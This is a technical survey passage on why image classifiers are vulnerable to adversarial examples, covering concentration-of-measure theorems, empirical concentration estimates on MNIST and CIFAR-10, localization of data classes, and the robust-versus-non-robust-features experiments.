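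The result is much weaker for maximum distance, which most benchmarks of robust accuracy use. The same formula holds, but ε can no longer exceed 1, and at 8/255 the formula gives a negative number. A sharper version of the bound guarantees only that 6.3% of the class that fills half of the cube is vulnerable. A simple classifier shows that this bound can't be noticeably improved. It labels each picture by whether the value of one particular pixel is above one half. An attacker who may change every pixel by 8/255 can flip only the pictures in which that pixel is within 8/255 of one half, which make up 6.3% of the class whether the picture has ten pixels or ten million. Every picture lies within 0.5 of the classifier's border in both distances, but 0.5 is half of the entire range in maximum distance and tiny next to the cube's Euclidean diagonal of 55.

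Having many classes helps the attacker. If a class fills one thousandth of the cube and the classifier labels it perfectly, the sharper bound at 8/255 guarantees that almost a quarter of the class is attackable.

As on the sphere, the bound is uninformative for classes that occupy too little space. If all 3,072 values may change by 8/255, a Euclidean distance of 1.74, the theorem gives no useful bound for a class that fills less than about seven millionths of the cube. A class is this small if each of the 3,072 values stays out of just 0.4% of its range. More generally, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that if a class fits into a volume of exp(−λn) and the attacker's mean squared change per entry is γ, the bound becomes useless in high dimensions once λ exceeds πγ. Such data are called localized, meaning that most of the probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. An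 uninformative bound doesn't rule out nearby errors, since a class in a tiny region may still lie right next to another class. Whether real images are localized has to be measured.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that extra dimensions need not affect robustness. Replacing each pixel in 28-by-28 pictures of handwritten digits with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. A classifier for the large pictures can also classify the small ones if they are enlarged first, and a classifier for the small pictures can classify the large ones if each block is averaged into one pixel. An attack of Euclidean size ε on the small pictures corresponds to one of size 2ε on the large ones. But the large pictures are also twice as long as vectors, so the best achievable robustness is the same relative to their size. The limit on robustness depends on how widely the data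 spread through the space, and copying pixels does not spread them further.

### From a few errors to errors nearby

The theorems about error regions assume that a classifier already makes some errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in n-dimensional space, where a classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if the classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. A fraction p of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean.

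The proof relies on an older isoperimetric theorem, which shows that the errors are as far as possible from the other points on the sphere when they all lie in one cap around a pole. In n dimensions, a single coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that holds 1% of the sphere consists of the points more than about 2.33/√n above the equator. In 500 dimensions that height is only 0.10. The cap extends almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are, so the average distance to it is also about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require lowering the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

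Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with networks trained on 500-dimensional data. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows, both for a small network suited to the task and for one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Another network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search from random points on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

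Errors near every input are not inevitable in this task, however. The small network computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, and it classifies perfectly if all 500 weights, suitably scaled, lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such weights. With a million training examples, 325 of the 500 weights were outside the range. Their effects nearly always cancelled out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10^−20, but there were still errors that an attacker could reach. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method needs only a modest amount of data to produce a nearly perfect classifier that also resists attacks. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost exactly r√2 apart, so the method can use the distances between points to identify which sphere they are on.

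Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument holds in any concentrated space, not only on a sphere, and does not need an isoperimetric inequality. The concentration function α(b) of a space is the largest share of probability that can lie more than a distance b from a set with probability at least one half. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero for small b. If a classifier's error rate is larger than α(b₁), an attacker who can move each input by up to b₁ can bring more than half of all inputs into the error region. An attacker who can move them a further b₂ can bring in all but a share of at most α(b₂).

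The proof uses the definition of α twice. Suppose the b₁-expansion of the error region covered no more than half of the space. The set S of remaining points would then have probability at least one half, so its own b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁) of the space. The error region is larger than that, so part of it would lie within b₁ of S. This is impossible, because every point in S is farther than b₁ from every error. The expanded error region therefore covers more than half of the space, and expanding it again by b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) uncovered.

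Many familiar spaces are concentrated enough to be normal Lévy families, in which α(b) is at most k₁ × exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. If distances are scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart, examples include spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions with Euclidean distance, and random permutations with distance measured by the number of positions that differ. In these spaces, a constant error rate, such as 1%, puts an error within a distance of order 1/√n of almost every input.

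Product distributions with Hamming distance are another example. In a product distribution, the entries of the input are independent of each other but may each follow a different distribution. The random bit strings that Diochnos and colleagues studied are a special case. Unscaled Hamming distances are of order n rather than 1, so the attack needs changes to about √n entries. If the error rate is μ and the attacker wants to reach all but a fraction γ of inputs, then

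√(n × ln(1/(μγ)))

changes are enough. For μ = γ = 1%, this is about 3.03√n. An attacker would have to change 304 of 10,000 entries, or 3%, and 3,035 of a million, or 0.3%.

Because this formula covers so many distributions, its bound is looser. At a 1% error rate, it puts half of all inputs within 2.3√n changes of an error, about twice the number Diochnos and colleagues proved for random bits.

The theorem does not guarantee nearby errors when errors are very rare, just as the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues do not when classes are very concentrated. If the error rate shrinks as exp(−0.01n), the number of changes given by the formula is at least 10% of the entries, however large n is. For 10,000 entries, that error rate is about 10^−43. No test could measure a rate that low, but a perfect or nearly perfect classifier could have one. The assumption that entries are independent limits the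 theorem's practical use more, since neither pixels nor the stones on a Go board are independent.

### Data generated from Gaussian codes

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a generator g produces each image from a code z, a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. The images themselves need not be spread evenly or have independent pixels. Image-generating networks of the time worked like this, typically with d around 100. The paper also assumes that g is smooth. In the simplest case, this means that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most a constant L times that distance.

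Take any classifier that gives no label to more than half of the images. Their theorem says that the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the codes, an image has a length of about √d. With L = 1, the perturbation has a length of 2, while an image has a length of about 10 when d = 100 and about 100 when d = 10,000.

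The proof takes one label at a time. The codes whose images lack that label hold at least half of the Gaussian probability, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, their (η/L)-expansion contains nearly all of it. Any code with the label that lies in this expansion is within η/L of a code with a different label, and because the generator is smooth, the two images are at most η apart. Summing over the labels gives the bound. The generator could also have produced the altered image, so a defence that only rejects unnatural images would not help.

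The dimension that matters here is d, the number of independent factors behind the images, not the number of pixels. A second theorem covers transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and no class is too close to half of the data, then a single perturbation changes both answers on at least the same share of images as before, minus 2δ. With η = 2L and δ = 1%, this share is still at least 81%.

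The theorem counts any change of prediction, so it also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people keep the same answer under every small perturbation, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional code can describe natural images. The theorem can therefore be read as an argument either that all classifiers are fragile or that its own assumptions fail for photographs.

They also compared the bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem implied that a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length would change the label for a quarter of images. The most robust network they tested, from 2018, reached the same failure rate at 0.2%. The bound would have allowed it to be about fifty times as robust, so something other than the geometry must account for most of that network's weakness. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues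 found that networks trained for robustness still failed under very small changes.

### Finding the errors

These theorems all prove that an error exists nearby, but they do not show how to find it. Shafahi and colleagues list the computational difficulty of finding one among the ways a classifier might escape attack in practice. Attackers of neural networks usually follow the gradient, as in the method of Goodfellow and colleagues. This often works very well but has no general guarantee, and finding the nearest error is known to be computationally hard in the worst case.

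For product distributions, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gave the first algorithm guaranteed to find the nearby errors in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It worked only when errors were fairly common. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed most of that restriction. Its algorithm needs at most a constant factor more changes than the existence theorem guarantees are enough, and it runs in time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/γ. It therefore remains practical in principle for an error rate such as 1/n, but not for one that is exponentially small.

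The algorithm goes through the input's entries in order. At each one, it uses random completions of the later entries to estimate how much a different value would multiply the chance of ending up in the error region, and it changes the entry if the gain is large enough. It doesn't need to see the actual later entries to decide. The same result holds when each entry's distribution depends on the earlier ones, as long as the later entries depend on the changes already made.

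Etesami and colleagues proved that two simpler strategies need exponentially many test inputs on average: choosing all the inputs in advance, and testing only inputs close to the original. An efficient search has to learn from inputs far outside the permitted distance, even though the error it finds lies within it. It also has to be able to check whether any given input is an error. An attacker can get the model's answer by querying it, but needs another source for the true label.

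The table compares the results by their assumptions and by which of the five claims they support: existence, nearness, findability, cheapness and persistence. A result that covers every classifier meeting its conditions also covers a retrained classifier that still meets them. Nearness therefore persists after a repair in this limited sense, but this does not imply that anyone can find the new errors.

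| Result | Data | Classifier | Distance | Claims reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Many input numbers | Linear, or nearly so | Maximum | Nearness, findability and cheapness, for these models only |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Class density not exponentially peaked | Any, even perfect; class gets at most half the sphere | Along the surface, hence also Euclidean and maximum | Nearness of a different label |
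| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Class density not exponentially peaked | Any, even perfect; class gets at most half the cube | Euclidean or Hamming; weak for maximum | Nearness of a different label |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | Any that makes some errors | Euclidean | Nearness of an error |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space, including product distributions | Any whose errors are not exponentially rare | The one in which the space is concentrated | Nearness of an error |
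| Fawzi and colleagues | Smoothly generated from many Gaussian numbers | Any, even perfect; no label on more than half the data | Any in which the generator is smooth | Nearness of a different label, shared between similar models |
| Etesami and colleagues | Product distributions | Any whose errors are not too rare | Hamming | Nearness and findability of an error, if the attacker can check for errors |

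## Do real data meet the conditions of the geometric theorems?

The geometric theorems guarantee nearby errors, or nearby changes of label, only when the data spread widely through the input space. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers must test this condition on samples. Most tests use two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10.

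### Estimating concentration from a sample

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of pictures. A small perturbation can turn most pictures into errors if the errors are scattered among the other pictures, but very few if the errors all lie in a remote corner of the space. To measure concentration, researchers look for the best case for the defender. Among all regions that hold at least a share α of the probability, they seek the one whose ε-expansion, the set of all points within ε of the region, holds the least probability. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a smaller share of pictures within ε of an error.

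*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a calculation. The researchers used a sample of pictures in place of the unknown distribution and searched only among regions of a simple shape. For maximum distance, each region was everything outside a set of T boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if T and the sample grow together. The regions have to be simple because flexible ones overfit. When the researchers tried regions defined by neural networks, the results on the training pictures did not carry over to new ones. The box search puts boxes around the dense clusters of pictures and leaves the errors outside, since an error close to a dense cluster would put the whole cluster within reach.

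If the search finds a region that barely grows when expanded, an imperfect classifier can still be robust on these data. Failing to find one is only weak evidence against such a classifier, because the search may have missed a better region with a different shape.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better regions by replacing the boxes with half-spaces, which are the best possible regions for some Gaussian distributions. A half-space contains every picture x for which a weighted sum w·x + b is zero or less. In maximum distance, a picture outside the half-space is (w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) away from it, so they looked for directions in which pictures vary a lot compared with the sum of the absolute weights. Average brightness is a simple example. Suppose a classifier's errors are the darkest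 5% of pictures. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can change the average brightness by at most 8/255, or 3% of the full range, and so can succeed only with pictures that are already nearly as dark.

One test compared the half-space and box methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. If errors make up 5% of the data and the attacker may change each number by up to one standard deviation, at least 26.0% of points must be within reach of an error. The half-space method estimated this minimum at 26.4%, and the box method at 89.8%.

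The table gives both estimates for real images. Each is the share of images still within reach of an error after the method had made that share as small as it could, measured on images not used in the search.

| Pictures | Errors before the attack | Largest change per value | Within reach, boxes (2019) | Within reach, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
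| MNIST | about 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Even the 2019 estimates left a large gap between what the data allow and what networks achieved. The network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* misclassified 12.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures before an attack and 53.0% after changes of up to 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of similar size, containing 14.2% of pictures, and only 29.2% of pictures were within 8/255 of it. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the network's error after an attack was 10.7%. That is close to the 8.3% found for the region but far above the half-space estimate of 1.8%, which shows that the network was not near the limit.

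Prescott and colleagues construct the robust classifier on paper rather than training it, by assigning the true label everywhere outside the region and a wrong one inside. They leave open whether any training method could learn it. Their result shows, at least for maximum distance, that concentration does not force a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10 to have errors near most pictures.

### The best robust accuracy so far

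RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench*, the top CIFAR-10 model as of July 2026 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. (A chart caption in the same paper gives robust accuracy on this test as 27–64%, which is too low for the best models.) The attack raises the model's error rate from 6.4% to 24.7%. For the best half-space, the same perturbation size raises the error rate only from 5.2% to 6.3%.

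Part of this difference comes from how the leaderboard counts errors. RobustBench keeps the original label as the correct answer even if the attack has made the picture unrecognizable or changed what it shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and people also misclassified many of the altered pictures that this network got wrong. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, even for people, and the raw difference overstates how far networks fall short. The half-space estimates avoid this labeling problem because they use the error-region definition.

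### Duplicated pixels

Concentration might still matter more for larger pictures. To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST pictures enlarged by duplicating pixels. They had proved that this enlargement does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the length of the picture. Yet with ordinary training, networks for larger pictures were much easier to fool. This added vulnerability must have come from the training, because the data did not make it unavoidable.

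Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures, removed the effect. The perturbation needed to fool the network doubled when the pictures grew from 28 to 56 pixels across, and doubled again at 112 pixels. The pictures' Euclidean length also doubles at each step, so the networks' robustness relative to that length stayed the same.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10. The two tasks have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but CIFAR-10 was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the data distribution matters more than dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so each class of digits fills very little of the cube and its density has a very high peak, and the theorems guarantee little about such classes. CIFAR-10 pictures are more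 varied and spread more widely.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest that classifiers are weak on CIFAR-10 partly because of a stricter limit on what any classifier could achieve there. The concentration estimates give this little support. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 region that grew only from 5.1% to 6.6% under Euclidean changes of up to 0.98. But those estimates concern errors, and CIFAR-10 classes could still lie closer to each other than digit classes do.

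### Localized and separated classes

The theorems on nearby labels give no useful guarantee for localized distributions. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that this is more than a gap in the theorems, because a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. Their inputs are points in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier is right on all but a share δ of inputs even after any Euclidean perturbation of size ε. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

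C × exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the part of the ball that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and with C as the largest of these volumes.

The proof depends on how quickly high-dimensional shapes lose volume when their edges are trimmed. Every input of a class that is safe from attack lies in what remains of the classifier's region for that class after a layer of thickness ε is trimmed from its edge. In n dimensions, trimming a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume, which is 73% in three dimensions and about one part in 10^46 in 1,000 dimensions. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share of its volume. So if most of a class is safe, most of its probability must lie in the tiny part of the region that remains.

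Two classes can share the same tiny region, so localization alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must have a region S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of size ε. It assigns label k to everything within ε of S_k and handles the overlaps separately. The condition uses 2ε because an input that starts more than 2ε from another class's region is still more than ε from it after the attack.

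Three ways of placing two classes in a cube of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 illustrate the two results:

- **Not localized.** Each class fills half of the cube. Any classifier that gives each class half of the cube has a wrong answer within a Euclidean distance of 1 for at least 98.6% of inputs.
- **Localized and separated.** In class A every number is below 0.4, and in class B every number is above 0.6. Each class fills about one part in 10^1,222 of the cube. A classifier can simply check whether the average is above 0.5. To move the average by 0.1, an attacker needs a Euclidean distance of at least 5.5.
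- **Localized but not separated.** In both classes every number is below 0.4. The first number is below 0.2 in class A and above 0.2 in class B. The classes are even smaller than in the previous arrangement, but an attacker can move any input into the other class by changing one number by about 0.2 at most.

The classes do not have to be completely separate. Pal and colleagues give an example of two thin slabs that cross, like two sheets of card slotted together. A classifier fails only near the crossing, which contains about 2% of the data when the slabs are very thin and the perturbation is 0.01.

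Pal and colleagues argue that photographs are probably localized, because people recognize them quite robustly. Their theorem does not show how to train a robust classifier, and nobody has a practical way to check whether classes of real photographs are separated enough.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly and tested whether attacks become easier as the number of dimensions grows. MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are all small, and comparing different collections mixes the effects of size and content. They therefore shrank three collections of large pictures to several sizes. The collections were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators.

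To estimate how much space a class fills, they put a box around all of its pictures, with the edges aligned to the directions in which the pictures vary most. They calculated λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n, where n is the number of values in a picture. A class with λ = 0.80 fills as much of the cube as a smaller cube with edges of 0.45, and a class with λ = 2.91 fills as much as one with edges of 0.05.

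This method needs more pictures than dimensions, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, and used pictures no larger than 96 by 96 pixels. The altered copies are not a true sample of the class. At 96 by 96 pixels, there were also barely more pictures than the 27,648 dimensions, so the box probably fits the sample too tightly and exaggerates the rise in λ. But λ was already well above zero at 32 by 32 pixels, where this problem is much smaller.

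For the attacks, they trained 192 networks on pictures from 64 to 400 pixels across. They used four network designs, each with no defence, adversarial training or one of two methods of cleaning up the input. The attack changed each picture along the gradient until the network misclassified it. The table shows the change needed to make the most robust network at each size misclassify 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The mean squared change is the average of the squared changes to all values in the picture, and the last column gives the equivalent Euclidean distance.

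| Pictures | Average λ per class, 32 → 96 pixels | Mean squared change (millionths), 64 → 400 pixels | Euclidean distance, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 → 2.91 | 667 → 43 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 0.82 → 2.27 | 316 → 57 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 → 2.70 | 71 → 3 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for AI-generated pictures. For seeds, the typical change per value therefore fell from 6.6/255 to 1.7/255. The total Euclidean distance rose, but by much less than the length of the pictures, which grew by a factor of 6.25. Attacks became easier relative to the size of the picture, but not in absolute distance.

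Concentration of measure can't explain these attacks. The theorem for the cube gives a useful guarantee only if the mean squared change is larger than about λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that is 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its full range. At every resolution, the attacks needed a mean squared change less than a hundredth as large. The networks also became easier to fool as resolution rose, even though the classes moved further from the theorem's conditions.

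Dimension still mattered, because only the resolution changed while the pictures, labels and network designs stayed the same. One possible reason is that many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear models. Adversarial training may also have been relatively weaker for large pictures, since it used the same step size and number of steps at every resolution. That cannot be the whole reason, because networks trained without adversarial training usually became easier to fool too.

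The data did not make the increase unavoidable, however. A classifier for large pictures could shrink each picture by averaging blocks of pixels, then apply the robust network for small pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value to fool this classifier as to fool the small-picture network. The classifier would lose the fine detail that helps accuracy on large pictures. The trained networks were much easier to fool than this classifier would be, so the cause has to involve how they use the extra pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the increase is due to geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

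### How much of the space a network gives to each class

Real pictures fill a tiny part of the input space, but a classifier also has to label everything else. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that adversarial examples arise from how networks divide up this remaining space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

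They estimate the dimension of this set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances v₁, …, v_D of the samples along their D principal directions:

(v₁ + … + v_D)² / (v₁² + … + v_D²).

It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and D if the variation is the same in every direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. For sets with many dimensions, this estimate gives only a lower bound.

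The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network's sets and about 20 for real pictures. For an ordinary network trained on larger ImageNet pictures, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave a similar result whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or random letters.

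To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The number 6 comes from the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so the whole difference in those directions counts towards the distance. In the other d directions the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

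In simulations with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones (a fall in distance from about 22 to 7). An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255 can move a picture by at most 1.74, so the ellipsoid model by itself does not explain attacks this small. The distance also depends on the size of the ellipsoid, and for a full-dimensional ball with a radius of only 1, the formula gives a squared distance of 468, almost as large as for a single point.

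Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70%. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and random noise was farther from the lower-dimensional manifolds. The average squared distance ranged from close to zero to about 600, and distances from real pictures followed the same pattern. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of real pictures. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

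These correlations fit the idea that high dimension makes networks fragile, but they do not establish it. Better adversarial training could make a network more robust and shrink its perceptual manifolds as a side effect. Part of the link between dimension and distance also comes from how the samples were made. They started as random noise, which has nearly the full number of dimensions, so if a tiny change makes the network confident, the samples remain almost as spread out as the noise. One network reached a robust accuracy of 43% even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a good deal of robustness is possible without low dimension. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Training networks to do this and checking whether robust accuracy rises would test the theory more directly.

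## Do models fail because they rely on predictive but fragile features?

Classifiers of real pictures could be far more robust than any yet trained, so part of the explanation must lie in what training produces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training works as intended. A network trained for accuracy learns to use any pattern that predicts the label. Some patterns in photographs predict the label well but are so faint that people never notice them, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

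### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues define three kinds:

- A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label: E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation δ: E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
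- It is a useful non-robust feature if it meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0.

Suppose an input has two numbers. The first averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.89 and the second 0.98. If an attacker can change each number by 0.2, their usefulness falls to 0.72 and −0.98, so the second number now reliably predicts the wrong label.

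The most accurate linear rule weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives a weight of 4 to the first number and 250 to the second. This rule gets about one in 30 million inputs wrong normally, but almost all of them wrong under attack. A rule that uses only the first number is right 97.7% of the time normally and 94.5% under attack. Training for accuracy alone favours the rule that uses both numbers.

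For data like these, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Under the attacker's limit, a change of 0.2 counts the same in every direction. The accurate rule in effect measures changes against the natural variation of the data, and 0.2 is ten standard deviations for the second number. A feature is therefore fragile only relative to a chosen way of measuring distance. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small.

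### Two altered training sets

Nobody has a list of the features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to edit the training pictures. Their first experiment used an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they took another picture at random and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the edited picture the original's label. It should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, while everything else comes from an unrelated picture. They then trained a new network on the edited pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to edit the pictures.

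The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures, before and after attacks limited by Euclidean distance.

| Training | No attack | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures edited with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures edited with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

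Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness with the right data. But the robust network had already learned to resist attacks, and the edited pictures may have passed this resistance on. The experiment also doesn't show that the features lost in the editing were useful for classification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment with the stronger AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Robust accuracy was 18.9% against changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, and 12.4% when every pixel value could change by up to 4/255.

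The second experiment tests usefulness directly. Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture a new label, either at random or by moving to the next class in a fixed order, which relabelled every dog as "frog" and every frog as "horse". They then changed each picture, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network also gave it the new label. To a person, the results look like normal pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

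| Labels in training | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, pictures unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, pictures perturbed | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class, pictures perturbed | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a network that learned only from what people can see would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The perturbations were the only link between the label "frog" and real frogs, and the network learned enough from them to classify normal pictures far better than chance, so the fragile patterns must carry real information about the classes. This makes the second experiment much stronger evidence than the first.

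A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against a robust network, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible but wrong rule. The main result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test pictures, where the networks trained on perturbed pictures scored 55% with random labels and 44% with next-class labels.

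The random-label result is weaker evidence because the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slight blue tint for planes, and a network could learn from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The next-class version's accuracy of 43.7% is lower but more convincing, because any traces would have to compete with the full-strength visible features of the original class, and a network that learned from those features would learn the wrong rule.

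### One reliable feature and many weak ones

If fragile features carry information that robust ones lack, a classifier that ignores the fragile ones must lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task in which this loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The remaining d numbers are independent of each other given y, and each is normally distributed with mean η × y and standard deviation 1.

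With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak number has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change each number by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign right only 0.1% of the time. The first number is always +1 or −1, so the same attack cannot change its sign.

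Any classifier that is 99% accurate on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, for the following reasons:

1. The first number is wrong in 5% of inputs. In these conflict cases, only the weak numbers carry evidence for the true label.
2. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, and therefore on at most a fifth of the conflict cases. In at least 80% of them, it has to overrule the first number.
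3. The attacker takes the 95% of inputs whose first number is right and shifts every weak number by 0.06 towards the other label. The weak numbers now follow exactly the distribution of the other label, so these inputs are indistinguishable from conflict cases. The classifier overrules the first number in at least 80% of them, and this time it is wrong. It stays right on at most 20% of 95%, or 19% of all inputs.
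4. In the other 5%, the first number was wrong to begin with, so after the attack every number fits the other label. The classifier gets such an input right only if it would have made an error on an ordinary input that looks the same. Errors of this kind use up the 1% allowance and gain far less robust accuracy than errors on conflict cases, so the cap stays at 19%.

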